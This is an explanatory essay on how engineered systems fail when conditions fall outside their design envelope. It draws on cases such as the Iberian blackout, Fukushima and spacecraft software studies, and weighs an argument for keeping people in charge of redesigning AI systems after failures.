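# Human intervention and redesign after systems fail outside their design envelope

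## What does it mean for a system to fail outside its design envelope?

Every engineered system has a design envelope, the range of conditions its designers built it for and expect it to work in. These conditions include temperatures, loads, speeds, users and the kinds of trouble the designers anticipated. Some of the worst engineering failures happen when conditions move outside that range. People usually then try to limit the damage, get the system running again and change it so that it doesn't fail the same way twice. Engineers have long experience of this work in aviation, nuclear power and electricity supply. It is now also part of a debate about whether people should keep the job of redesigning artificial intelligence (AI) systems after they fail.

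### Three envelopes

The most literal design envelope is an aircraft's flight envelope, the set of speed and altitude combinations at which it can hold steady, level flight. These combinations fill a bounded region on a graph of altitude against speed, and Embry-Riddle's *Airplane Performance Envelopes*, a university textbook chapter, explains what sets each edge. At the low-speed edge, the wing stalls, meaning it no longer produces enough lift to carry the weight. At the high-speed edge, the engines run out of thrust, or the airflow starts to shake the airframe. The top edge is the aircraft's ceiling, the height at which its best rate of climb has dropped to zero.

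These edges move from flight to flight. The stall speed in level flight is

V = √(2W / (ρ · S · C))

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C the wing's maximum lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and on whether the flaps are out. An aircraft that weighs 21 per cent more therefore stalls at a speed 10 per cent higher. A speed that was comfortable on Monday can lie outside the envelope on Tuesday.

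In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Standards* (2020) for small aircraft require manufacturers to determine a "structural design envelope" of speeds, weights, altitudes and loads, and to show that the structure holds up throughout it. As a margin, the structure must also support one and a half times the loads that designers derive from the envelope, and stay free of flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration, at speeds "sufficiently beyond" it. Manufacturers can choose not to certify an aircraft for certain kinds of icing, but they must then forbid pilots to fly into those conditions intentionally.

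The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* describes a postulated accident that builders must design a nuclear plant to withstand without losing the equipment that protects public health and safety. Its entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* covers sequences of events that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan withstood the 2011 earthquake, but the tsunami that followed was beyond the plant's design basis and came over the seawall.

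The limits of a design envelope are partly a decision. The US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* definition refers to values that engineers have chosen "as reference bounds of design". Designers may leave a condition outside the envelope because they never thought of it or because they decided it was too rare to build for. In both cases the condition is unanticipated, in the sense that the design does not provide for it.

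An automated vehicle's design envelope is written down as its operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, repeats the industry's usual definition: the operating conditions in which the makers specifically designed a driving system to function, including restrictions of place, surroundings and time of day. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a feature that drives only in slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. Another is a vehicle that stays within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Manufacturers describe the domain of their own products, according to Mobility Engineering's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD*. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must detect when the conditions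 of its domain no longer hold, and then hand control back to a driver or bring itself to a safe state.

Most systems have no document that sets out their design envelope, but David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems break down, thinks they all have limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, he argues that because resources are finite and surroundings change, every system, however successful, meets events outside its limits. The people in charge tend to misjudge where those limits are, and to be too confident in their judgment. Woods also holds that systems are generally more brittle than those people realise, meaning that performance collapses at the limits rather than declining gradually.

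### Worn parts, slips and attacks

An envelope failure occurs when a system fails because its design made no provision for the conditions it met. This can happen even when every component works as specified, every operator follows the procedure and nobody intends harm. Many other failures happen well inside the envelope. Parts wear out, and designers expect them to, which is why the FAA has manufacturers develop inspections to catch "foreseeable causes of strength degradation". The remedy is usually a new part of the same design. Operators also make mistakes in conditions that suit the system, such as when a pilot pulls the wrong lever on a clear day. A deliberate attack differs from an envelope failure because someone looks for a condition that will defeat the design and then brings it about.

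Real accidents are seldom clear-cut. On 28 April 2025 the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official investigation in the trade magazine POWER, reports that the grid began to oscillate shortly after noon. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage began to climb again.

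Many wind and solar plants had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Operators use it to control voltage. In some large plants, the control settings tied this absorption to output, so when output fell, absorption fell too. The voltage rose, and protective devices disconnected equipment. Each disconnection removed more absorption, which raised the voltage further. The grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. Its automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the cascade.

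That last fact points to an envelope failure, as does the expert panel's finding, which ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, summarised as a combination of "many interacting factors". The operators' measures against the oscillations were hardly a mistake, though they contributed to the collapse. Spain's big utilities instead blame the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reported that Marina Serrano, president of their association, Aelec, accused it of running the system that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (the heavy spinning generators of conventional power stations, which help to steady the grid). She also accused it of failing to correct a structural weakness in voltage control that had already set off several warnings.

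If she is right, somebody knew about the condition and did not act on it. The utilities have an obvious interest in who is blamed, but that does not make her wrong, and the panel's own list of causes includes gaps in voltage control. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, also named voltage control as the problem. The same ninety seconds can fairly be described as an unforeseen combination, an operator's error and a neglected warning.

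### Four kinds of knowledge

The dispute over the blackout is largely about what people knew beforehand. In *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) sort failures on that basis. They represent a design as a table in which each row is one combination of sensor readings and surroundings, and each entry records whether the design copes. Their simple example is a washing machine that senses only the weight of a load (light or heavy) and its dirtiness (mild or dirty), so its table has four rows. Real systems have far more. Haug and colleagues assume that every component works flawlessly, so any failure is due to the design and not to worn parts. They then take three categories from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, and add a fourth.

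Known knowns are the entries that the designers have filled in. For example, they know that the machine gets a light, dirty load clean. A known unknown is a row whose entry is blank because nobody has tested that case yet. Haug and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf. All the wolves in its training pictures appeared with snow, so the network had learned to detect snow, and the husky appeared with snow too. The programmers could not have tested every picture, and they had not tested this one.

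Unknown unknowns are conditions that the design doesn't account for and that even a well-informed designer did not expect. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning satellite system Oko reported sunlight reflected off clouds as incoming American missiles. Overlooked knowns are also missing from the design, but the designer recognizes afterwards that leaving them out was an oversight. Self-driving software has mistaken plastic bags for rocks and for deer, though any experienced driver has seen a bag blow across a road. Haug and colleagues also count as an overlooked known the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

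These last two categories are hard to tell apart. Under Haug and colleagues' definition, an overlooked known is obvious once someone has observed it, but many things are obvious in hindsight. A specialist in satellite optics might say that glare off clouds belonged in Oko's table from the start. The classification depends partly on whether we count only the design team's knowledge or also that of anyone they could have consulted. The difference matters in practice because designers can discover an overlooked known by asking the right person, whereas only a test or an accident will reveal an unknown unknown.

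### Intervention, recovery and redesign

Responding to a system failure involves three separate jobs, all of which the Iberian blackout required. Intervention is action during the failure to limit the harm. Recovery returns the system to working order with its design unchanged. Redesign changes the system so that it can handle the condition that made it fail.

Control-room operators had about half an hour between the first oscillation, at 12:03, and the final rise in voltage. They needed the skill to read a live system and quickly choose a remedy without being able to see all its side effects. Once the cascade began, they had less than a minute and a half, so automatic protection effectively took over.

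Recovery took up to 12 hours in Portugal and as many as 16 in some regions of Spain, according to POWER. *The Iberian Outage* (T&D World, 2026) describes how the national grid operators, REN in Portugal and Red Eléctrica in Spain, each carried out a restoration plan, while their French counterpart, RTE, dealt with a small area across the border. In such a restoration, certain power stations have to start without any outside supply, which is called a black start, and operators then coordinate to rebuild the network around them piece by piece. The process evidently worked, but *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that it had never been fully tested. The restored grid had the same design as the one that had failed.

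Redesign has taken far longer. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators needed almost eleven months to produce its final report, which required reconstruction and modelling. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, people from Red Eléctrica and other affected operators could take part, but the panel's two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian companies that the blackout had not directly affected. The panel's recommendations include stronger voltage support, better monitoring, common rules for regulating voltage across Europe and regular black-start tests, according to T&D World. The panel could only recommend these changes, which grid operators, plant owners and regulators have to make. Eighteen months after the blackout, the Spanish regulator was still pressing Red Eléctrica to exercise more control over the stations that restart the supply.

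The same division of labour appears in organisations that run large digital services. Woods describes engineers who quickly spot an anomaly, step in to block a cascade and prepare to recover operations. Soon afterwards, they hold a blameless review to revise how they manage the infrastructure.

### Two ways to be in the loop

Keeping a "human in the loop" can mean either of two arrangements. In the first, a person must act or give approval before the system acts. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in charge when the Oko satellite system raised its alarm, was in the loop in this sense. He told his superiors that he suspected a malfunction, and Haug and colleagues write that he refused to act on the warning. He may have saved millions of lives. He did not change the satellite system, and until somebody did, another bright cloud could have set off a false alarm.

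In the second arrangement, a person must approve any change to the system's design, whether a person or a machine makes it. An FAA official who rules on an aircraft's type certificate, the agency's approval of its design, is in the loop in this way. The agency's standards also apply to changes to that certificate. The official has no role in flying the aircraft, which is left to a pilot who has no say over its design.

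Human control over a system's actions can exist without human control over its redesign, and vice versa. A self-driving car may choose every turn by itself while its maker's engineers decide on each software update. A system could, in principle, need a person's approval for every action but rewrite its own software without approval. Petrov's case is therefore relevant to human control over actions, but hardly to control over redesign.

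### The argument in outline

The argument about AI concerns the second arrangement, control over changes to the design. In its plainest form it has four premises:

1. Unintended failures of engineered systems mostly come from unanticipated conditions.
2. A system that such a condition has defeated is badly placed to repair itself.
3. People are better placed to repair and redesign it.
4. AI systems will meet unanticipated conditions too.

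Therefore, people should stay in the loop to redesign AI systems.

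## Do most unintended failures come from conditions nobody anticipated?

The first premise is a claim about frequency, and researchers have been counting the causes of failures in spacecraft, aircraft and cloud services for more than thirty years. Few of them set out to test a claim like this. They sorted failures by the part that broke or the stage at which a mistake was introduced, so we have to reinterpret their categories before using them to test the premise.

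### Spacecraft before and after launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, studied software errors that engineers found while testing two NASA missions, Voyager and Galileo. She traced those with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the flaw in the working process that made the human error likely.

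About half the faults (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo) were in functions that the software had but performed wrongly. In other cases, the programmers had left out an operation, often a check that incoming data made sense, or had set a limit to the wrong value. The main human error behind all of these faults was misunderstanding the requirements, which state what the software must do. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved a missing requirement.

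Missing requirements, the closest category in Lutz's data to unanticipated conditions, account for less than half of the cases. Even that share overstates how many failures came from unanticipated conditions, because a requirement can also be missing when someone knew about the condition but never told the programmers. Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Many of those faults would count as known conditions that were overlooked.

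Engineers caught these errors before launch. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined 189 reports of the most critical in-flight anomalies on seven spacecraft and found that 44 had prompted a change to the flight software. Eleven of the 44 led to a new requirement, and seven of those eleven concerned rare events. In one case, both units in a redundant pair failed, which made a message queue overflow. In another, debris drifted out and interfered with a spacecraft's ability to work out its position. The other four new requirements compensated for hardware that had broken or behaved oddly.

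The seven make up 16 per cent of the 44 reports. The largest group, fifteen, were plain corrections to the code, such as adjusting a timeout. The other 145 reports led to changes in procedures, ground software or documentation. Lutz and Mikulski did not sort these in the same way, so the share of surprises among all 189 is unknown. They did show that the new requirements filled gaps rather than correcting wrong requirements. In a later article, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), they argue that spacecraft projects are still discovering what their software has to do during deployment and afterwards.

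Prokop comes closest to asking this question directly in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. She and two NASA teams collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. They judged that additional code could have averted 22 of the incidents, or 40 per cent. In nine incidents, or 16 per cent, all of them among those 22, they thought the project could not reasonably have known about the condition in advance. Prokop calls these unknown-unknowns.

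The teams included only incidents in which software had behaved unexpectedly, which should favour surprises, but they still judged five in six to be knowable. Prokop warns that this judgement is highly subjective. For example, she classifies the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a single unknown-unknown, though the first had exposed the condition months before the second.

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson (2004) studied five accidents from 1996 to 2000 in depth, including the explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket and the loss of two Mars probes. The technical details differed, but she found similar organisational failings behind them, including complacency about software, blurred responsibility and poor flow of information. All five are also in Prokop's collection, and Prokop classes none of them as an unknown-unknown. One of the Mars probes was lost because of a mix-up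 between metric and imperial units, and a military satellite ended up in a useless orbit because somebody had left a decimal point out of a data file. Five hand-picked accidents can't show what share of failures are unforeseeable, but they are some evidence against the view that most spacecraft failures are.

### Outages in the cloud

In a larger count, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used news reports and companies' own post-mortems from 2009 to 2015 to identify 597 unplanned outages at 32 online services, including Gmail, Facebook and Netflix. The reports did not reveal a cause for 355 of the outages. The researchers tagged the other 242 with one or more causes, using 340 tags in total. Upgrades accounted for 16 per cent of the tags, network failures and software bugs for 15 per cent each, misconfiguration for 10 per cent and overload for 9 per cent.

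The tags don't distinguish unanticipated conditions from anticipated ones. Some overloads happened on Christmas Eve and New Year's Eve, so they are hard to call unanticipated. Failures after upgrades are more ambiguous. Developers had tested the new software, but it misbehaved once it ran in the full system, with all its traffic and other software. They knew that upgrades in general cause trouble without knowing that a particular one would.

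Failures of networks, power, storage, servers and other hardware make up 30 per cent of the tags. Every large provider anticipates these failures and keeps spares running, so something else also had to go wrong for an outage to follow. Gunawi and colleagues found cases in which the system never detected the failure, the switch to the backup did not work, or the backup had failed too.

This dataset can't provide a reliable estimate of the share of outages caused by unanticipated conditions, because the causes of three in five outages are unknown and popular services attract more headlines. Better data have been slow to arrive. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) reports that cloud services still have no standard evaluation of their reliability, whereas two federal agencies evaluate the reliability of American cars.

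### Errors the software had already reported

The strongest quantitative evidence against the premise comes from researchers who could read the code. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, drew a random sample of 198 severe failures from the bug-tracking databases of five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. They read the developers' discussions, the logs and the patches, and reproduced 73 of the failures. Forty-eight of the 198 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access to the system.

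In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected and signalled a non-fatal error, but the code meant to handle it did so badly. Sometimes the developers had written almost no handling code. In one system, the handler for one error contained only a logging statement and the comment "TODO". When that error occurred, jobs hung on a cluster of 4,000 machines, and a user complained of having to log in to every one of them to clean up.

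Trivial mistakes like this accounted for 35 per cent of the catastrophic failures. In another 23 per cent, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the bug. In a further 34 per cent, Yuan and colleagues judged that the developers had not anticipated the error scenario. In their example, a single computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The system accepted these reports and marked good data as unrecoverable for everybody.

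By this count, conditions nobody anticipated caused less than half of the catastrophic failures in these systems. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half.

Some evidence, however, suggests that developers did not fully anticipate the conditions. Of all 198 failures, 77 per cent required more than one event, and in 88 per cent of those the order of events mattered. Developers had often foreseen the error but not the sequence of events that led to it. An error handler is also weak evidence of foresight, because four of the five systems are written in Java, which requires programmers to write handlers for many kinds of error whether or not they expect them to occur. One developer filled a handler with the comment "Will never happen", although an arithmetic overflow could cause the error. Another, who apparently did not know how the error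 could occur, wrote "Why this can happen? Ask God not me."

### Accidents that had happened before

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who worked on safety at the British company ICI, thought industry's main problem was forgetting. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he argued that the same accidents keep happening. In a typical case, workers open a pipe or pump for maintenance when nobody has properly sealed it off from the rest of the plant. After the fire or poisoning, the company investigates and introduces a stricter procedure. Years later, when the people who remember the reason for it have moved on, somebody drops the procedure because it looks like a waste of time, and the accident happens again.

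Kletz collected cases to teach from them, and repeated accidents make the best lessons, so we can't use his books to estimate how often accidents repeat. But the books show that a condition can be thoroughly known, documented and even designed against, and still kill people in a mature industry.

The sociologist Barry Turner studied official British inquiries into disasters and set out his conclusions in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He described an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which warning signs accumulate but nobody puts them together. Different people have different parts of the information, and someone who has most of it may lack the standing to make anyone listen.

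One of his cases was the crash at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, when an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing. Eleven people died. The crossing gave road users 24 seconds' warning, and the transporter needed about a minute to get across. The railway knew the warning time, and the haulage firm was in a position to know how long the transporter needed. The firm had already had a narrow escape at another automatic crossing and had written to the railway about it.

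Turner's account fits the spacecraft studies fairly well. The interface faults Lutz described arose between teams, and Leveson repeatedly found limited communication channels. In each case, the organisation as a whole had knowledge that was missing from the design.

### Who anticipated the wave at Fukushima?

The tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 at first seems to be a clear example of an unanticipated condition. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), by then assumed that a tsunami would reach about six metres, and the main reactor buildings stood on ground ten metres above the sea. The water rose to around fourteen or fifteen metres.

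Yet in 2002 a Japanese government body had said that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including the stretch opposite the plant. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers had the resulting tsunami calculated, and the estimate was a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the estimate. They asked a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method, and did not build new defences in the meantime. The company reported the estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

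Whether a condition was anticipated depends on whose expectations count. Fukushima Daiichi was not designed for a fifteen-metre wave, but some seismologists thought one possible, and TEPCO's engineers had estimated its height. The company's managers had seen the estimate and regarded it as hypothetical. The regulator had known of it for less than a week when the wave struck.

Japanese institutions have also disagreed about whether the Fukushima accident was foreseeable. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that people could and should have foreseen it. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the plant's operator about 13 trillion yen in damages. A higher court considered the same tsunami calculation and overturned that ruling in 2025, finding that the executives could not have been expected to foresee such a tsunami.

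The claim that most unintended failures come from conditions nobody anticipated is meaningful only if we specify who "nobody" refers to. If it means nobody anywhere, Fukushima is not an example, and hardly any famous disaster is. If it means that the people in charge of the design had not provided for the conditions, Fukushima qualifies, but so do many cases of negligence.

### Why good engineering makes the premise truer

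The studies so far seem to count against the idea that most unintended failures come from unanticipated conditions, but they record only failures and leave out the occasions when a system met a difficult condition and coped. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains none of the many errors that the software handled correctly. This matters because the proportion of failures that come from unanticipated conditions depends heavily on how well the system handles anticipated ones.

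An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that a system meets 1,000 different conditions, all equally often. Its designers anticipated 990 of them and missed ten, and the system always fails when it meets one of those ten. If each condition occurs 1,000 times, the ten cause 10,000 failures. The number of failures from the other 990 depends on how reliably the system handles them:

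| Anticipated occurrences handled correctly | Failures from anticipated conditions | Failures from unanticipated conditions | Unanticipated share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 990 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 95% | 49,500 | 10,000 | 17% |

The designers' foresight is identical in all three rows. Only the quality of the routine engineering changes, and it moves the unanticipated share from about a sixth to nine-tenths. In general, if u is the fraction of occurrences that are unanticipated and f is the failure rate on the rest, the unanticipated share of failures is

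u / (u + (1 − u) · f)

With u at 1 per cent, the share passes one half when f drops to about 1 per cent. The premise therefore fits well-engineered systems best. The system in the top row fails less than a fifth as often as the one in the bottom row, so when most of a system's failures are surprises, its builders may have done nearly everything else right.

Both assumptions in the example favour the premise. Designers are more likely to miss rare conditions than common ones. If each of the ten missed conditions occurs only a tenth as often as the others, the share in the top row falls from 91 per cent to about 50. Systems also sometimes survive conditions nobody planned for, because engineers build in margins, as they do for aircraft structures.

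Lutz and Mikulski compared critical anomalies on spacecraft in flight with Lutz's earlier results from testing. Requirements had been involved in most of the critical anomalies during testing but in only a few after launch. They took this as a sign that testing had removed most of the ordinary defects. The requirements still to be discovered involved subtle or rare circumstances. They also quote a 1993 paper by Herbert Hecht, who found that an inability to handle several rare conditions at once was a prominent cause of failure "in well-tested systems".

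The systems Yuan and colleagues studied had also been through a lot of testing, yet most of their catastrophic failures were avoidable, probably because a single system can be well engineered in some places and badly in others. Developers had tested everyday operations, such as reading and writing data, very heavily, but had sometimes never run the error-handling code. Standards also varied between projects. Cassandra's developers were unusually careful with error handling, and two of the 40 Cassandra failures sampled were catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase.

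### Hindsight and definitions

Almost every judgement in this section was made after the event. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome rate it as having been more likely than people who don't. Investigators who know which wave arrived will find the memo that predicted it, but they have little reason to look for memos that predicted events that never happened. This doubt applies to Turner's warnings and the 15.7-metre estimate, though a specific figure in a company's own files is stronger than most such evidence.

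Hindsight makes failures look more foreseeable than they were, which leads people to undercount those caused by unanticipated conditions. Loose definitions can have the opposite effect. If we treat a failure as proof that the designers did not anticipate the condition, because they would otherwise have provided for it, then every design failure comes from an unanticipated condition and no study could find otherwise.

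Whether a failure counts as unanticipated also depends on how much detail is used to describe it. Every accident is new if the description includes the exact sequence of restarts and writes on a particular version of a database. But "the backup did not start" describes accidents going back a century, and at that level of detail hardly any are new. Kletz could therefore see repetition and Hecht could see rare combinations without either being mistaken.

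The share of Prokop's 55 incidents that count as unanticipated ranges from zero to 100 per cent, depending on the definition. All of them count if any unexpected software behaviour qualifies, since she included only incidents of that kind. Counting only those with missing code gives 40 per cent, and counting only those where the project could not reasonably have known about the condition gives 16 per cent. She points out that engineers could arguably have discovered even these conditions in advance with unlimited time and money, which would reduce the figure to zero. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* revisits earlier quantitative studies of software's role partly to explain why accidents also need a qualitative understanding, and this wide range supports that view.

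A fair test would define "unanticipated" before anyone looked at the cases. One reasonable rule is that a condition counts as unanticipated only if no earlier test, complaint, calculation or accident that the designers could have known about had shown it in enough detail to act on. Fukushima and the Hixon crash would not count under that rule, but the debris that blinded a spacecraft might. Reports written at the time would also help. The spacecraft operators in Lutz and Mikulski's study filled in the first part of each form when the anomaly occurred, before anyone knew the explanation.

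### How much of the premise survives

The argument about AI requires only that some failures, not most, come from conditions nobody anticipated. Even if surprises cause only one serious failure in six, somebody has to change the system after each of those failures. A TODO left in an error handler also requires a design change, though making it takes little imagination.

Researchers who judged failures case by case have attributed between about a sixth and two-fifths of them to missing provisions or unforeseen scenarios, so "most" is too strong for engineered systems in general. The evidence best supports a narrower claim about systems that almost always handle the conditions their designers planned for. In these systems, conditions and combinations that the design did not provide for probably cause a large share of the remaining serious failures, and sometimes the majority, though in many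 of these cases somebody knew about the conditions beforehand.

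## Why can designers not foresee everything?

Researchers have offered four explanations for why failures still surprise careful designers. There may be too many conditions to check, or protection against the rare ones may cost more than it seems to be worth. Small faults may combine in ways that nobody would think to look for, and accepted engineering knowledge is sometimes wrong.

### Too many combinations

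Haug and colleagues' table for the two-sensor washing machine has four rows, which they call contingencies. A designer could test all four in an afternoon. A third sensor, to tell light fabrics from heavy ones, would double the number of rows to eight, and each further two-valued sensor would double it again. Twenty sensors would give 1,048,576 rows, which would take about two years to test at one a minute, day and night.

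The machine's surroundings multiply the total too. If a system has A sensors with s possible readings each, and E variables with t values each describe its surroundings, the number of contingencies is

t^E · s^A

If the laundry room can be cold, mild or hot, the washing machine's table grows from four rows to twelve. A designer who never thought about room temperature and tested the machine in a mild laboratory would believe the table was complete when eight of the twelve rows were untested.

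This arithmetic explains why designers leave rows untested better than why they leave out a variable such as room temperature. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018) explain such omissions in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* by arguing that a real environment is always richer than any model of it, so some design faults are inescapable. They think a design can still work if its surroundings are stable enough to produce only a few minor exceptions, but that this is often too much to hope for in a human society.

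How fast the table grows also depends on how the system uses its sensors. It has a million rows only if the right response depends on all twenty readings together. If each sensor controls its own action and none affects the others, the designer can check them one at a time, which takes only 40 cases for twenty two-valued sensors. Five three-valued variables in the surroundings would still multiply either count by 243, turning the 40 cases into 9,720 and the million rows into about 255 million. Haug and colleagues therefore favour loosely connected designs, though they admit that after testing the parts separately, somebody still has to find out how they perform together.

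One objection is that most combinations never occur. Haug and colleagues calculate that the number of possible colour images of 100 by 100 pixels has 28,855 digits. They add the numbers of possible values for the three colour channels when they should multiply them, and the correct figure is more than 72,000 digits. But as they point out, almost all of these images are random noise that no camera will ever record. Experts can also leave out many other cases. Someone who knows which detergent is hardest on the machine can test only that one.

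Good testing can also find many faults without trying every combination in the table. Eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of readings from twenty two-valued sensors, so a fault that depends on only two readings should show up quickly. These tests can miss faults that depend on three or more readings, or on the order of events, which the table does not record. Yuan and colleagues found that order mattered in most of the multi-event failures they studied.

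Operators can sometimes test a system in the place where they will use it, so they don't have to imagine every possible setting in advance. When a ship with the US Navy's Aegis combat system arrives in a new region, the crew disables the firing hardware and runs the system to see whether anything there would make it shoot in peacetime.

Nobody knows what fraction of contingencies would lead to a failure, and it probably varies enormously between systems, so the number of contingencies is a poor guide to how many surprises to expect. But the number does show that designers of any complicated system have to decide which contingencies to ignore.

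### The price of protection

Even a designer who could list every condition would have to decide how many resources to devote to each. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argue that this choice makes high-performance systems robust to the uncertainties they were designed for but extremely sensitive to others.

One example is a forest on a square grid. A spark lands somewhere and burns every tree connected to that spot. Lines of empty squares act as firebreaks but produce no timber. The planner knows where sparks usually fall and wants to keep as many trees as possible, on average, after a fire. The best layouts have many small plots where sparks are common and a few large plots where they are rare. On a 32-by-32 grid, the surviving trees filled more than 90 per cent of the squares on average.

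This success depends on details. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next plot. If sparks start to fall evenly across the whole forest, the biggest plots burn most often because they are the easiest to hit.

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, turned this trade-off into a more general problem of dividing up resources, which Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, later set out in detail. Each condition i has a probability p(i), receives an amount of protection r(i), and causes a loss l(i) that shrinks as the protection grows. The designers have a fixed budget R and minimise the expected loss:

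minimise Σ p(i) · l(i), with Σ r(i) ≤ R

Suppose designers must divide a protection budget of 10 between two conditions, one with a probability p of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The loss from each condition is 1/r, where r is the amount of protection against it. Extra protection against a condition therefore reduces the expected loss at a rate of p/r². If that rate were higher for one condition, the designers could reduce the expected loss by moving some of the budget to it, so the rates must be equal at the optimum. This makes the protection proportional to the square root of the probability. The square roots are about 0.995 and 0.1, so the common condition gets 9.09 and the rare one 0.91.

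| Protection (common, rare) | Expected loss at 99 to 1 | Expected loss if both become equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 9.09, 0.91 (the optimum) | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 8, 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 5, 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The optimised design loses much less than an even split as long as the probabilities do not change. But once the rare condition makes up more than about 9 per cent of events, the even split does better, and if the two conditions become equally likely, the optimised design loses three times as much as the even split. Designers in effect assign a probability of zero to a condition they never thought of, so the design gives no protection against it and the formula puts no limit on the loss.

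This explanation differs from the one for the washing machine's table because the designers may know all about the rare condition. They leave the system exposed because they think the condition is unlikely, which is sensible until the probabilities change.

Evidence that real systems work like this is thin. The budget model predicts that the sizes of losses follow a power law. In a two-dimensional system such as a forest, quadrupling the size threshold should roughly halve the frequency of losses at or above it. Manning and colleagues say this prediction agrees well with data on wildfires and power cuts. However, other mechanisms also produce power laws, and Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential feature of their theory.

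The main objection is that nobody has to design this close to the optimum. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved the forest problem again for a planner averse to very large fires. On a 128 by 128 grid, the pure optimum had an average yield of 0.904. Strong risk aversion reduced the yield to 0.900, and still stronger aversion reduced it to 0.888, but the biggest fires became much rarer and losing the whole forest became impossible.

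The middle row of the table illustrates the same point, since moving about one unit of protection to the rare condition raises the expected loss by only 7 per cent but nearly halves the loss if the probabilities change. The forest results don't establish as much, because Newman and colleagues only conjecture that their cautious layouts would cope better with a change in where the sparks fall. They also warn that caution could reduce performance considerably more in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's.

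Carlson and Doyle had already noted that engineers commonly back off from peak performance, so the disagreement is mostly about how much performance they must give up to gain robustness. Their later article *Complexity and robustness* (2002) claimed that intricate structure and this mixture of robustness and fragility are "inevitably intertwined". Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Mechanics*, report a counterexample in which a simulated vehicle fleet became much more robust to unpredicted changes, without losing efficiency, when its components had partly overlapping functions. Such an improvement is always possible if the original design was not the best available, and real designs seldom are. But one simulated fleet is not enough to estimate how often engineers will find such improvements.

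### Small faults that combine

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some disasters can happen without a rare condition or a serious mistake. A complicated machine always has something slightly wrong with it, such as a sticking valve or a blown fuse. Engineers expect these faults and design the machine to tolerate them, but occasionally several combine and make the whole system fail.

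Perrow's model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Downer (2010) retells in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped some valves and cut off cold water to the cooling system. The valves on the backup supply were shut, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have warned the operators. A relief valve then stuck open, but another light indicated that it had closed. (Downer mistakenly says that the valve failed to open.) None of these faults was remarkable by itself, since valves stick and indicator lights give false readings in every power station.

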